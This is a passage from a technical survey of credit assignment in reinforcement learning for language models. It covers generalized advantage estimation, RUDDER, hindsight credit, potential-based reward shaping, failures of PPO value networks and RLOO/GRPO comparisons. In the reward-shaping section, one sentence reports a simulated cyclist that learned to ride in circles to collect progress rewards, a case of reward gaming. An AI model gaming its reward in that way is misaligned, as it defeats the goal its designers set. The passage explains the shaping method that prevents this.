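| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Monte Carlo looks best in this example because nothing in it is random. If each of the five later steps also adds a random reward of +1 or −1, the return has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The agent would then need about 20 episodes through the good door to estimate that door's value to within 0.5. TD learning can do better if many routes lead to the same later steps, because an episode on any of those routes improves the estimates used in the door's target.

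In text generation, a partial response contains all its earlier tokens, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Any benefit from TD learning therefore has to come from a value network that generalizes across similar partial responses.

Traces also give more credit to more recent steps, whether or not those steps caused the reward, as Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. In the first episode, the last step's estimate rises by 0.5 and the door's by only 0.3, although the last step had no influence on the reward.

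### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually calculates advantages with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the critic's error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, usually 1 in RLHF. The estimated advantage is a weighted sum of the current error and later ones:

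$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the current error $\delta_t$ remains. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, which is the Monte Carlo estimate with the critic as a baseline.

The table shows the advantages for one successful episode in the two-door example, without discounting. An untrained critic predicts zero everywhere. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 before the choice, because the policy picks each door half the time, and 1 at every step behind the good door.

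| Action | Untrained critic, $\lambda=0$ | Untrained critic, $\lambda=0.9$ | Untrained critic, $\lambda=1$ | Accurate critic, any $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the good door | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The accurate critic gives the right credit at every $\lambda$, since its only error occurs when the agent chooses the door. In a random environment, an accurate critic's later errors average zero but vary between episodes. A high $\lambda$ adds this variation to the estimate, while a low $\lambda$ removes most of it but depends more on the critic's predictions being right.

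Schulman's team considers bias a worse problem than variance because more samples can't remove bias. They tested GAE on simulated robots and a pole-balancing task. Pole balancing worked best with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99, and two-legged walking with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. For learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. With $\lambda = 0$, the bias was too large for good performance, although they note that other researchers had made one-step methods work on smaller control problems.

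Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic because, if the critic first fitted the new batch perfectly, every $\delta_t$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that batch.

### Moving the reward to the action that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) argues that delayed rewards hurt both temporal-difference (TD) learning and Monte Carlo methods. It proves that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay. For Monte Carlo, the number of states that a late reward affects can grow exponentially. With two random outcomes per step, there are 32 possible paths after five steps and about a million after 20, and a Monte Carlo estimate has to average over them.

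The effect of delay on TD learning depends on the learning rate. With the constant rate of 0.5, the good door's estimated value reaches half its true value after 11 episodes, and each extra step of delay adds two more episodes. If the rate in episode $n$ is $1/n$, which makes each estimate a plain average of its past targets, this takes roughly 160 episodes, and each extra step multiplies that number by about 2.7. High constant rates avoid this exponential growth but leave the estimates noisy.

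RUDDER's remedy is to pay the reward earlier. The total for each episode stays the same, so the best policies do too, but each action ideally receives the change in expected return that it caused:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}] = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. If we set the expected return before the first action to zero, choosing the good door earns 1 immediately and the later steps earn nothing. Learning an action's value then only requires averaging its immediate reward.

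Nobody knows these values in advance, so RUDDER trains a recurrent network on finished episodes to predict the final return at every step. The change from one prediction to the next becomes the new reward. But if later states reveal that an earlier action succeeded, the network may rely on those states and give the action no credit.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER was exponentially faster than TD learning with eligibility traces. On Atari games, it improved PPO's scores, most noticeably when rewards came late. Like GAE with $\lambda = 0$, RUDDER rewards an action for the change in predicted return. The main difference from TD learning is that RUDDER's predictor trains on complete episodes, so value doesn't have to move back one step at a time. A critic can also train on complete returns, as Schulman's critic did.

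*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later ways to split a return. One method learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. Another gives every step the same reward, much like the one-millionth shares of credit in Minsky's example.

### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan's team starts from the outcome and asks how relevant an earlier action was to reaching it. They compare the policy's probability of the action, $\pi(a \mid s)$, with the *hindsight probability* $h(a \mid s, s')$, which is how likely it is that the agent took the action, given that it later reached state $s'$. By Bayes' rule,

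$$\frac{h(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{reach } s' \mid s, a)}{P(\text{reach } s' \mid s)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference. To estimate an action's advantage, the method multiplies each later reward by the ratio minus 1, then averages over episodes.

In the two-door example, the agent collects the reward only if it chose the good door. Given the reward, the good door's hindsight probability is therefore 1, while its probability under the policy was 0.5, so the ratio is 2. A successful episode adds $(2-1) \cdot 1 = 1$ to the good door's estimate and $(0-1) \cdot 1 = -1$ to the bad door's, even though the agent didn't try the bad door. Half of all episodes succeed, so the averages are 0.5 and −0.5, which are the true advantages. The irrelevant actions get no credit, however close they are to the reward.

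The learner has to estimate the hindsight probabilities, and can do so by training a network to predict past actions from later states. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities efficiently from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) describes practical difficulties in estimating the ratio.

Language models pose a more basic problem because a later partial response contains every earlier token. The hindsight probability of the chosen token is therefore always 1, whether or not the token affected the return, and the method reduces to a Monte Carlo estimate. Harutyunyan and colleagues also propose conditioning on the final return instead of a later state, which avoids this problem. But that version assumes that any return could follow any action, which isn't true in the two-door example, so the bad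 door would get an advantage of 0 instead of −0.5.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can also add rewards along the way, a technique called *reward shaping*. The agent may then pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a destination, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

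Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 how to prevent this. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they let the designer assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Riding towards the destination now earns a bonus, but riding away again costs about as much. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

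$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains if the potential is zero in every final state, a condition stated in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward for transitions that doesn't have this form will make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

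The guarantee also holds with RLHF's KL penalty, since the extra rewards only add a constant for each prompt, which cancels.

The theorem does not address how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting with value estimates set by the potential. The potential therefore works like an initial guess at the values, which can be good or bad.

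The ideal potential is the value function. With $\Phi = V$ and no discount, choosing the good door immediately earns a shaped reward of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. At the last step, the potential falls from 1 to 0, which cancels the original reward of 1 and leaves no credit to assign. Schulman et al. showed that GAE applies this shaping with the critic's predictions as the potential. The shaped reward is $\delta_t$, and $\lambda$ discounts any delayed credit that remains because the critic is imperfect.

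Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping keeps the original late reward, so learning can still be exponentially slow. The objection holds for a fixed, hand-made potential, but using an accurate value function as the potential removes the delay completely. In practice, the benefit depends on how quickly the learner can get an accurate value function. The potential will change as it learns, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the guarantee extends to potentials that change over time.

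### How credit changes with the policy

The credit an action gets depends on what the policy does next. In the earlier example, leaving earned 0.6, while entering led to a second choice that earned 1 or 0. If the policy makes both choices at random, the advantage of entering is −0.05. If it still enters half the time but makes the second choice that earns 1 80% of the time, the advantage is +0.1.

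Each number is correct for its own policy. Earlier, a lagging critic caused the wrong sign, but here even perfect credit assignment initially trains the policy not to enter. Non-stationarity and credit assignment make each other worse in this case, because the policy then gets less practice at the second choice, and that practice could have made entering worthwhile.

Every method in this section has to adapt to these changes. *Hindsight-DICE* formulates credit assignment for a fixed policy, and Harutyunyan's hindsight probabilities also depend on the policy. RUDDER's ideal rewards are ideal for only one policy. Shaping with any fixed potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but the most useful potential, $V$, changes during training. Zhang makes the general point that different assumptions about what follows an action define different quantities, so "credit" is not a single quantity that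 some methods estimate better than others.

A long delay makes it harder for TD estimates to keep up with changing values. Suppose the agent with the two doors gets steadily better at collecting the reward, so that the true value of the good door rises by 0.01 per episode. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Monte Carlo estimate eventually trails the true value by 0.01 on average, while the one-step TD estimate trails it by 0.11, because each step between the door and the reward adds more lag. TD estimates are therefore most out of date for early actions, whose values also depend most on later behavior.

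In a game, a good action can also go unrewarded because of bad luck. When a language model writes a single response and a frozen reward model scores it, the only randomness after a given token comes from the policy's sampling of later tokens. The correct credit for that token, before any KL penalty, can therefore change only if the policy changes.

Small updates therefore help with both credit assignment and stale data. If a smaller learning rate fixes a failing run, that alone doesn't show whether the problem was credit assignment or stale data.

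## How a value network assigns credit to tokens, and how it fails

In RLHF with PPO, the value network assigns credit to tokens. The reward model gives the whole response one score, and PPO uses the value network's predictions for partial responses to turn that score into a separate advantage for each token.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and published the training logs. In one logged summary, the last token's reward is the reward model's score, 4.50, and every other token gets only its KL penalty. These penalties are small. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.07. Each token gets its penalty immediately, so only the score is delayed.

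Suppose the value network predicts 3.8 before a token and 4.2 after it, and the token's KL penalty is 0.07. The critic's error at that token is

$$\delta_t = -0.07 + 4.2 - 3.8 = 0.33.$$

Generalized advantage estimation adds the later prediction errors, multiplying each by $\lambda$ for every token of distance. A token therefore gets credit when the value network's prediction rises after it, and that credit is only as accurate as the network's predictions.

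### A value network that starts out wrong

Huang's team started the value network as a copy of the reward model, a common choice because both networks read text and output one number. But reward-model training only uses the output at the end of a response, and in all the reward models the team trained, the outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative. The table shows some of these earlier outputs for one summary, with the advantage the next token would get at $\lambda = 1$, ignoring KL penalties.

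| Summary so far | Reward model's output | Advantage of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| "Been with GF for" | −7.04 | 7.69 |
| "… leave me" | −3.93 | 4.58 |
| "… leave me alone" | −1.83 | 2.48 |
| "… leave me alone?" | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Finished summary | 0.65 | |

The early tokens get the most credit only because the text before them was unfinished.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this bias can ruin training on long chains of reasoning. The ByteDance team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, using verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The checker did not reward brevity, so the team looked at the advantages and found that they were higher for earlier tokens.

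The bias can shorten responses. Suppose every response earns a reward of 0, so all the true advantages are zero, but the value network's prediction starts at −4 and rises by 0.04 with each of 100 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token gets an advantage of 0.80 and the last one 0.04. Halfway through, the prediction is −2, so stopping there gets an advantage of $0 - (-2) = 2$, compared with 0.74 for continuing to the end. The policy therefore learns to stop early, even though all responses earn the same reward.

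To remedy this, Yuan pretrains the value network. A frozen policy generates responses, and the value network learns to predict each response's final reward from every prefix. With this pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

Huang's team recommended starting the value network from the reward model, and their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. But their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so this kind of error had far fewer tokens over which to build up.

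### A reward that fades with distance

Yuan and colleagues also blame the usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, which researchers adopted from work on games and simulated robots. With this setting, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^k$ in the estimate for a token $k$ places earlier.

| Distance from the final reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| 52 tokens | 7% |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% |
| 500 tokens | 7 in a trillion |

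Because of this decay, the policy's early tokens get almost all their credit from changes in the value network's predictions rather than directly from the outcome. If the value network trains with the same $\lambda$, its targets for early prefixes consist almost entirely of its own later predictions, so accurate values spread back slowly, as in the two-door example.

The team therefore trained the value network with $\lambda = 1$, so that its target at every prefix is the actual outcome, and kept $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy to limit noise. They argue that using separate values adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever the value network predicts, but this is true only when the policy also uses $\lambda = 1$. With a lower $\lambda$, a wrong prediction for the next state can reverse the sign of an update, as in the earlier choice between entering and leaving.

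Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) combines pretraining with separate settings. The paper reports that it raised accuracy on AIME, a US maths competition, from 5.6% to 49.0%. The lower figure comes from runs limited to about 8,000 tokens and the higher one from a run with 16,000, but the gain at equal length was still very large.

| Method | AIME accuracy, 8,000 tokens | AIME accuracy, 16,000 tokens |
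|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO without separate settings | 29.4% | |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

The ablations are weaker evidence about the causes than the paper suggests. It reports no result for removing pretraining alone, although the amount of pretraining did affect accuracy. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. When the team varied the policy's $\lambda$ and kept the value network's at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ settings also scored 29.4%, so that version probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, the ablation shows that the policy benefits from less noise, and no experiment isolates the harm from decay in the value network's targets.

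### Checking value networks against repeated sampling

A language model can restart from any partial response, so researchers can estimate a prefix's true value by sampling many continuations and averaging their rewards. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) used this method in *VinePPO* to test PPO's value network. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school and competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They tuned PPO carefully and settled on $\lambda = 1$, so decay from $\lambda$ can't explain their results.

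The team sampled 256 continuations from the end of each reasoning step and counted the value network's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of their average reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. The network often gave high values to prefixes from which the model almost always failed, and its errors grew later in the response. The team suspects that the network memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied text after them.

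In a harder test, closer to what credit assignment requires, the team sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the value network gave its highest prediction to the best one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the value network did little better.

Kazemnejad's method, VinePPO, replaces the value network with sampling during training. The current policy generates nine continuations from the end of each reasoning step. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in the continuations' average reward from the start of the step to its end. In one problem, $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$, and the task is to find $g(4)$. The mistake in the response is to calculate $f(4)$ instead of solving $f(x) = 4$. The step that introduces it gets an advantage of −0.6, and the steps that follow from the mistake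 get 0.

Estimating each value from nine samples is still noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.17. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions get advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. If the value estimate for the prefix between them were too low by chance, it would produce this pattern by lowering the first step's advantage and raising the second's.

VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and three other methods with both models and on both datasets. The table gives its cost on competition problems.

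| | 1.1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Time per training step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

For the smaller model, the average step times imply a speedup of only about 1.9 times, so the reported 3.0 may be too high. VinePPO also removes the value network, which takes 112 GB of memory for the 7-billion-parameter model.

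The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, so this is strong evidence that better token-level credit improves training with verifiable rewards. The improvement must come from less noise, because at $\lambda = 1$ the value network is only a baseline.

Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, and longer responses require much more computation. For a response with ten steps, each of the 90 continuations covers half the response on average, so together they are about 45 times its length. If a response is 20 times longer and its steps stay the same size, the continuations need about 400 times as many tokens.

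### Why the predictions are too flat

A value network can explain most of the variance in the true values without being able to rank two steps in the same response, because most of that variance can come from differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a value of 0.9 and half 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.16, and changes within responses add a variance of 0.01. A network that predicts only how hard the prompt is explains 94% of the total. Kazemnejad's value networks explained 70–90% of the variance, which is good by this standard measure but doesn't show whether they could rank steps within a response.

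Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems with checked answers, again with $\lambda = 1$. The true values often jumped between neighboring points in a response, while the value network's predictions hardly moved. During training, the network got better at telling correct responses from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. The team calls this *value flattening*.

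They trace it partly to the loss. With $\lambda = 1$, every prefix in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over the response, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalizes any variation within the response. If the predictions for a correct response are 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, the loss is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a constant 0.5. This penalty can't be the full explanation, because over enough responses the average loss is still lowest at the true values. The team also found that neighboring prefixes, which share nearly all their text, produce nearly the same gradient, so training on every token repeats similar updates.

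As a remedy, Li and colleagues apply the value loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, with a fourth near the end of long ones. Average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was smaller, from 48.5% to 50.5%. Three randomly placed points gave only 36.6%, even though they also limit the penalty on variation. The fixed positions clearly matter, but the reason is less certain. The value network's error fell by 11–36%, but this was measured at the same three positions it had been trained on.

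### Credit assignment or a lagging critic

A value network could also fail because the policy keeps changing, which makes the network's predictions out of date. The bias from initializing the value network from a reward model has a different cause, since it is present before the policy changes. The decay of the reward with distance is a classical credit assignment problem and would occur even with a frozen policy, although slow learning makes it harder for the value network to keep up with a changing one.

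*Hista and Numca* (2026) directly tests whether value predictions are flat because the value network lags behind a changing policy. It trains a value network on responses already generated by a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Even with the policy fixed, the predictions converged to roughly the average reward for each prompt, which is GRPO's baseline. Lag therefore isn't needed to explain why value networks fail to tell steps apart.

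The evidence for lag is weaker. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) got worse results with one value-network update per policy update than with two, and concluded that one was too few to track the policy. But a second update would also help a network that was simply undertrained. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces the value network with a small predictor that takes the policy's internal activations as input. This method beat PPO on average, and the paper suggests lag as a possible reason without testing it. In the RLHF summarization runs by Ackermann's team, resetting the value network made almost no difference. A cleaner test would be to stop updating the policy mid-run, keep training the value network on new responses, and measure how much of its error disappears.

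### Value networks that work

Several teams kept the value network and repaired it. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added seven techniques to PPO, including VC-PPO's, and beat GRPO and DAPO on AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model. One of the techniques adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward then reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, however long the response is. With $\alpha = 1.5$, that is 51%.

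Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the details that make value networks unstable. They reused the test from the FP16 experiments, a small set of maths problems that any sound method should learn to solve almost completely. The usual value network can output any number, and theirs predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Restricting its output to that range stabilized training. They also stopped rescaling advantages to a standard size in each batch, because rescaling magnifies noise once the policy solves nearly every problem. On larger maths datasets, the full recipe, which used only one response per prompt, matched or beat a method that compares 16.

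Qi and colleagues also show that explained variance, a common diagnostic for value networks, can mislead. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the value network soon explained nearly all the variance in its targets while the policy's training was unstable. The targets were easy to match because they were built from the network's own predictions. Comparing the predictions with actual outcomes avoids this problem.

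Developers discard the value network after training, so it can also use information hidden from the policy. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave it the solved grid while the policy filled in a Sudoku one cell at a time. Without the solution, judging a move requires solving much of the puzzle. Providing the solution gave the largest gain of their four experiments. It doesn't bias the policy gradient at $\lambda = 1$, because the solution is fixed before the policy chooses its move. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the value network generate text when it makes a prediction, and reports that such networks improve more with size than ordinary ones do, even when both fit a fixed set of values.

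The largest comparison suggests that the choice between PPO and GRPO depends on how many responses a developer can generate per update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran the two methods more than 1,200 times, 96 of them with language models, on tasks with automatic rewards. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses per update, and the methods tied at 2,048.

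A value network requires extra computation, but it can reduce the total when responses take a lot of computation to generate. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. These value networks were pretrained and used hidden information such as reference answers, so the results don't apply to the plain value network that Yuan's team started from. The terminal results also come from only one training seed.

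According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned value networks after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO in 2025, because the networks use memory, complicate the software and often predict badly. Interest has since returned, mainly for training agents on long tasks, where each response takes a lot of compute to generate. Hou and colleagues used a value network to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, with one response per prompt. They pretrained the value network on much more data than usual and froze its attention layers, to which they had traced most of its instability.

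## Giving the whole response one score

A developer can avoid the failures of a value network by training without one. Every token in a response then gets the same credit, regardless of how much it affected the score.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE can treat the whole response as a single action. It samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

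In RLHF, $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. The baseline $b$ can be a running average of past rewards, but that average does not depend on the prompt. A poor answer to an easy prompt can therefore score above the baseline, and the update then makes that answer more likely.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by sampling $k$ responses to each prompt and comparing each one with the others:

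$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and each response's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three. The responses that scored 1 each have an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and those that scored 0 each have an advantage of 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.

Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the expected gradient correct, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that response. Including it does little harm, because subtracting the mean of all $k$ rewards only multiplies the RLOO advantage by $(k-1)/k$, as Lambert shows. In the example, the advantages become 1/2 and −1/2, which has the same effect as cutting the learning rate by a quarter.

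GRPO uses this full-group mean and also divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. This division does change the objective, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. The table shows the advantages for groups of eight responses with pass-or-fail rewards.

| Correct responses | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
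|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Compared with RLOO, GRPO gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the rewards' standard deviation. Lambert points out that this gives less weight to a hard prompt with a single correct response, which may be the one worth learning from. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) classes GRPO's advantage estimate as biased and RLOO's as unbiased, and it reports that GRPO makes models overconfident when outcomes are partly random.

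### Why equal credit works on average

Equal credit looks unfair to individual tokens. If a response opens with a clear definition and later makes a factual error, its low score makes the clear definition less likely too. But the policy will write the same definition in other responses, many of them without the error. Averaged over everything that could follow a token, the reward is that token's expected return, and subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. So

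$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

The expected update weights each token by its true advantage, even though the update from any single sample does not. A token that doesn't affect the reward has zero advantage, so its expected update is zero.

Giving the whole response one score makes the gradient estimate noisy. Suppose a response has 101 tokens, and the policy picks each one from two options with equal probability. One token decides the reward, which is 1 for the good option and 0 for the bad one. The other 100 have no effect on the reward. If each choice has its own weight, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to that weight is 1/2 or −1/2. With a baseline of 1/2, the multiplier $R - b$ is also 1/2 or −1/2.

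For the deciding token, the two signs always match, so every sample contributes 1/4 in the right direction. For an irrelevant token, the signs match half the time, so its update is randomly 1/4 or −1/4, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/16. Over 100 irrelevant tokens, the variances add to 100/16, which is 100 times the squared signal of 1/16. Averaging over $n$ samples divides the noise variance by $n$, so it takes about 100 samples for the noise to fall to the size of the signal.

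Without the baseline, it would take about 200 samples. With a perfect value network, one would be enough, because the irrelevant tokens would all get an advantage of zero.

Wei and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the total reward is bounded and the true gradient doesn't shrink, the noise grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. They measure noise by the *noise scale*, the variance of a one-episode gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. It is 100 in the coin-flip example. In their tests of GRPO on two simulated control tasks, lengthening episodes from 5 to 200 actions raised the noise scale from 144 to 4,032 on a running robot and from 13 to 533 on a pendulum. Episodes 40 times as long were 28 and 41 times as noisy, close to what the simple calculation predicts.

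### Noise against bias

A larger batch averages out noise but can't correct the errors of a value network. Wei's team describes this trade-off with an approximate formula for how closely a batch's gradient points along the true one. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected cosine of the angle between them is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $\nu$ is the noise scale and $c$ is the cosine for an infinitely large batch. Suppose a method with a flawed value network has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a method with equal credit has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 episodes, the value network wins by 0.57 to 0.30. With 10,000, equal credit wins by 0.95 to 0.80. The two methods are level at 1,500.

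The formula closely matched measurements on the control tasks, and it helps explain why GRPO caught up with PPO at large batch sizes. GRPO needed larger batches when episodes were longer. On the pendulum, the batch size at which it overtook a heavily bootstrapped version of PPO rose from 4 with 5 actions per episode to 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200. The team didn't measure these quantities in a language model, where estimating the true gradient would take far more computation.

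Li and colleagues found that real value networks miss most changes in value within a response, so these networks also remove less noise than a perfect one would.

### The 2024 case against PPO

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere argued that this noise is not a practical problem in RLHF and that PPO's methods for reducing it do more harm than good.

They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and to answer users in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogues. The data included 93,000 human comparisons of summaries and 112,000 of dialogue responses. GPT-4 judged the trained models' outputs against reference summaries and the dialogue responses that people had preferred.

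The team first tested parts of PPO separately. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 on the Llama dialogue task steadily reduced the reward, so the bias added by bootstrapping evidently hurt more than the reduction in noise helped. Clipping was rarely active, and turning it off either slightly improved the results or left them unchanged.

They then compared complete methods. The table gives win rates in percent.

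| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

"Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping or importance ratio. It keeps the value network but uses it only as a baseline. On the Llama task, switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient added 20.3 points. Replacing the value network with a running average added 3.0 more, and comparing four responses per prompt added 8.8. Part of RLOO's lead may therefore come from the extra responses, which take time to generate, rather than from the simpler method.

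RLOO also used its samples better than RAFT, a method that imitates only the highest-scoring response in each group. Across the three tasks, RLOO with two responses had an average win rate of 61.3%, compared with 59.5% for RAFT with four. The low-scoring responses that RAFT discards evidently contain useful information.

Ahmadian's team attributes the results to the policy's strong starting point. Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, but they had started training from random or weak policies. A fine-tuned language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step but gives only a few of them much probability. In the Llama model, after the first token of a response, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 had more than 90%.

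The coin-flip calculation shows why this helps. If the policy picks one option for each irrelevant token with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, the variance of that token's gradient falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. The noise from 100 such tokens is then about 4 times the squared signal, so about 4 samples are enough instead of 100. But the noise still grows with length, so a response of 23,000 near-certain tokens, about the average for DeepSeek-R1 on competition maths, would require roughly 900 samples.

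### How far the result extends

The responses in these experiments were very short. On the Llama dialogue task, RLOO's responses averaged about 60 tokens and PPO's only 16.5. The PPO model's response to a question about why it hurts to stretch too hard was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model gave the same answer, followed by an explanation of the cause and how to avoid it. PPO's low score on this task may therefore reflect a run that had collapsed towards short answers. A badly initialized value network can cause such a collapse, although Ahmadian and colleagues did not test for this. They also tried only two learning rates for PPO, compared with three for RLOO.

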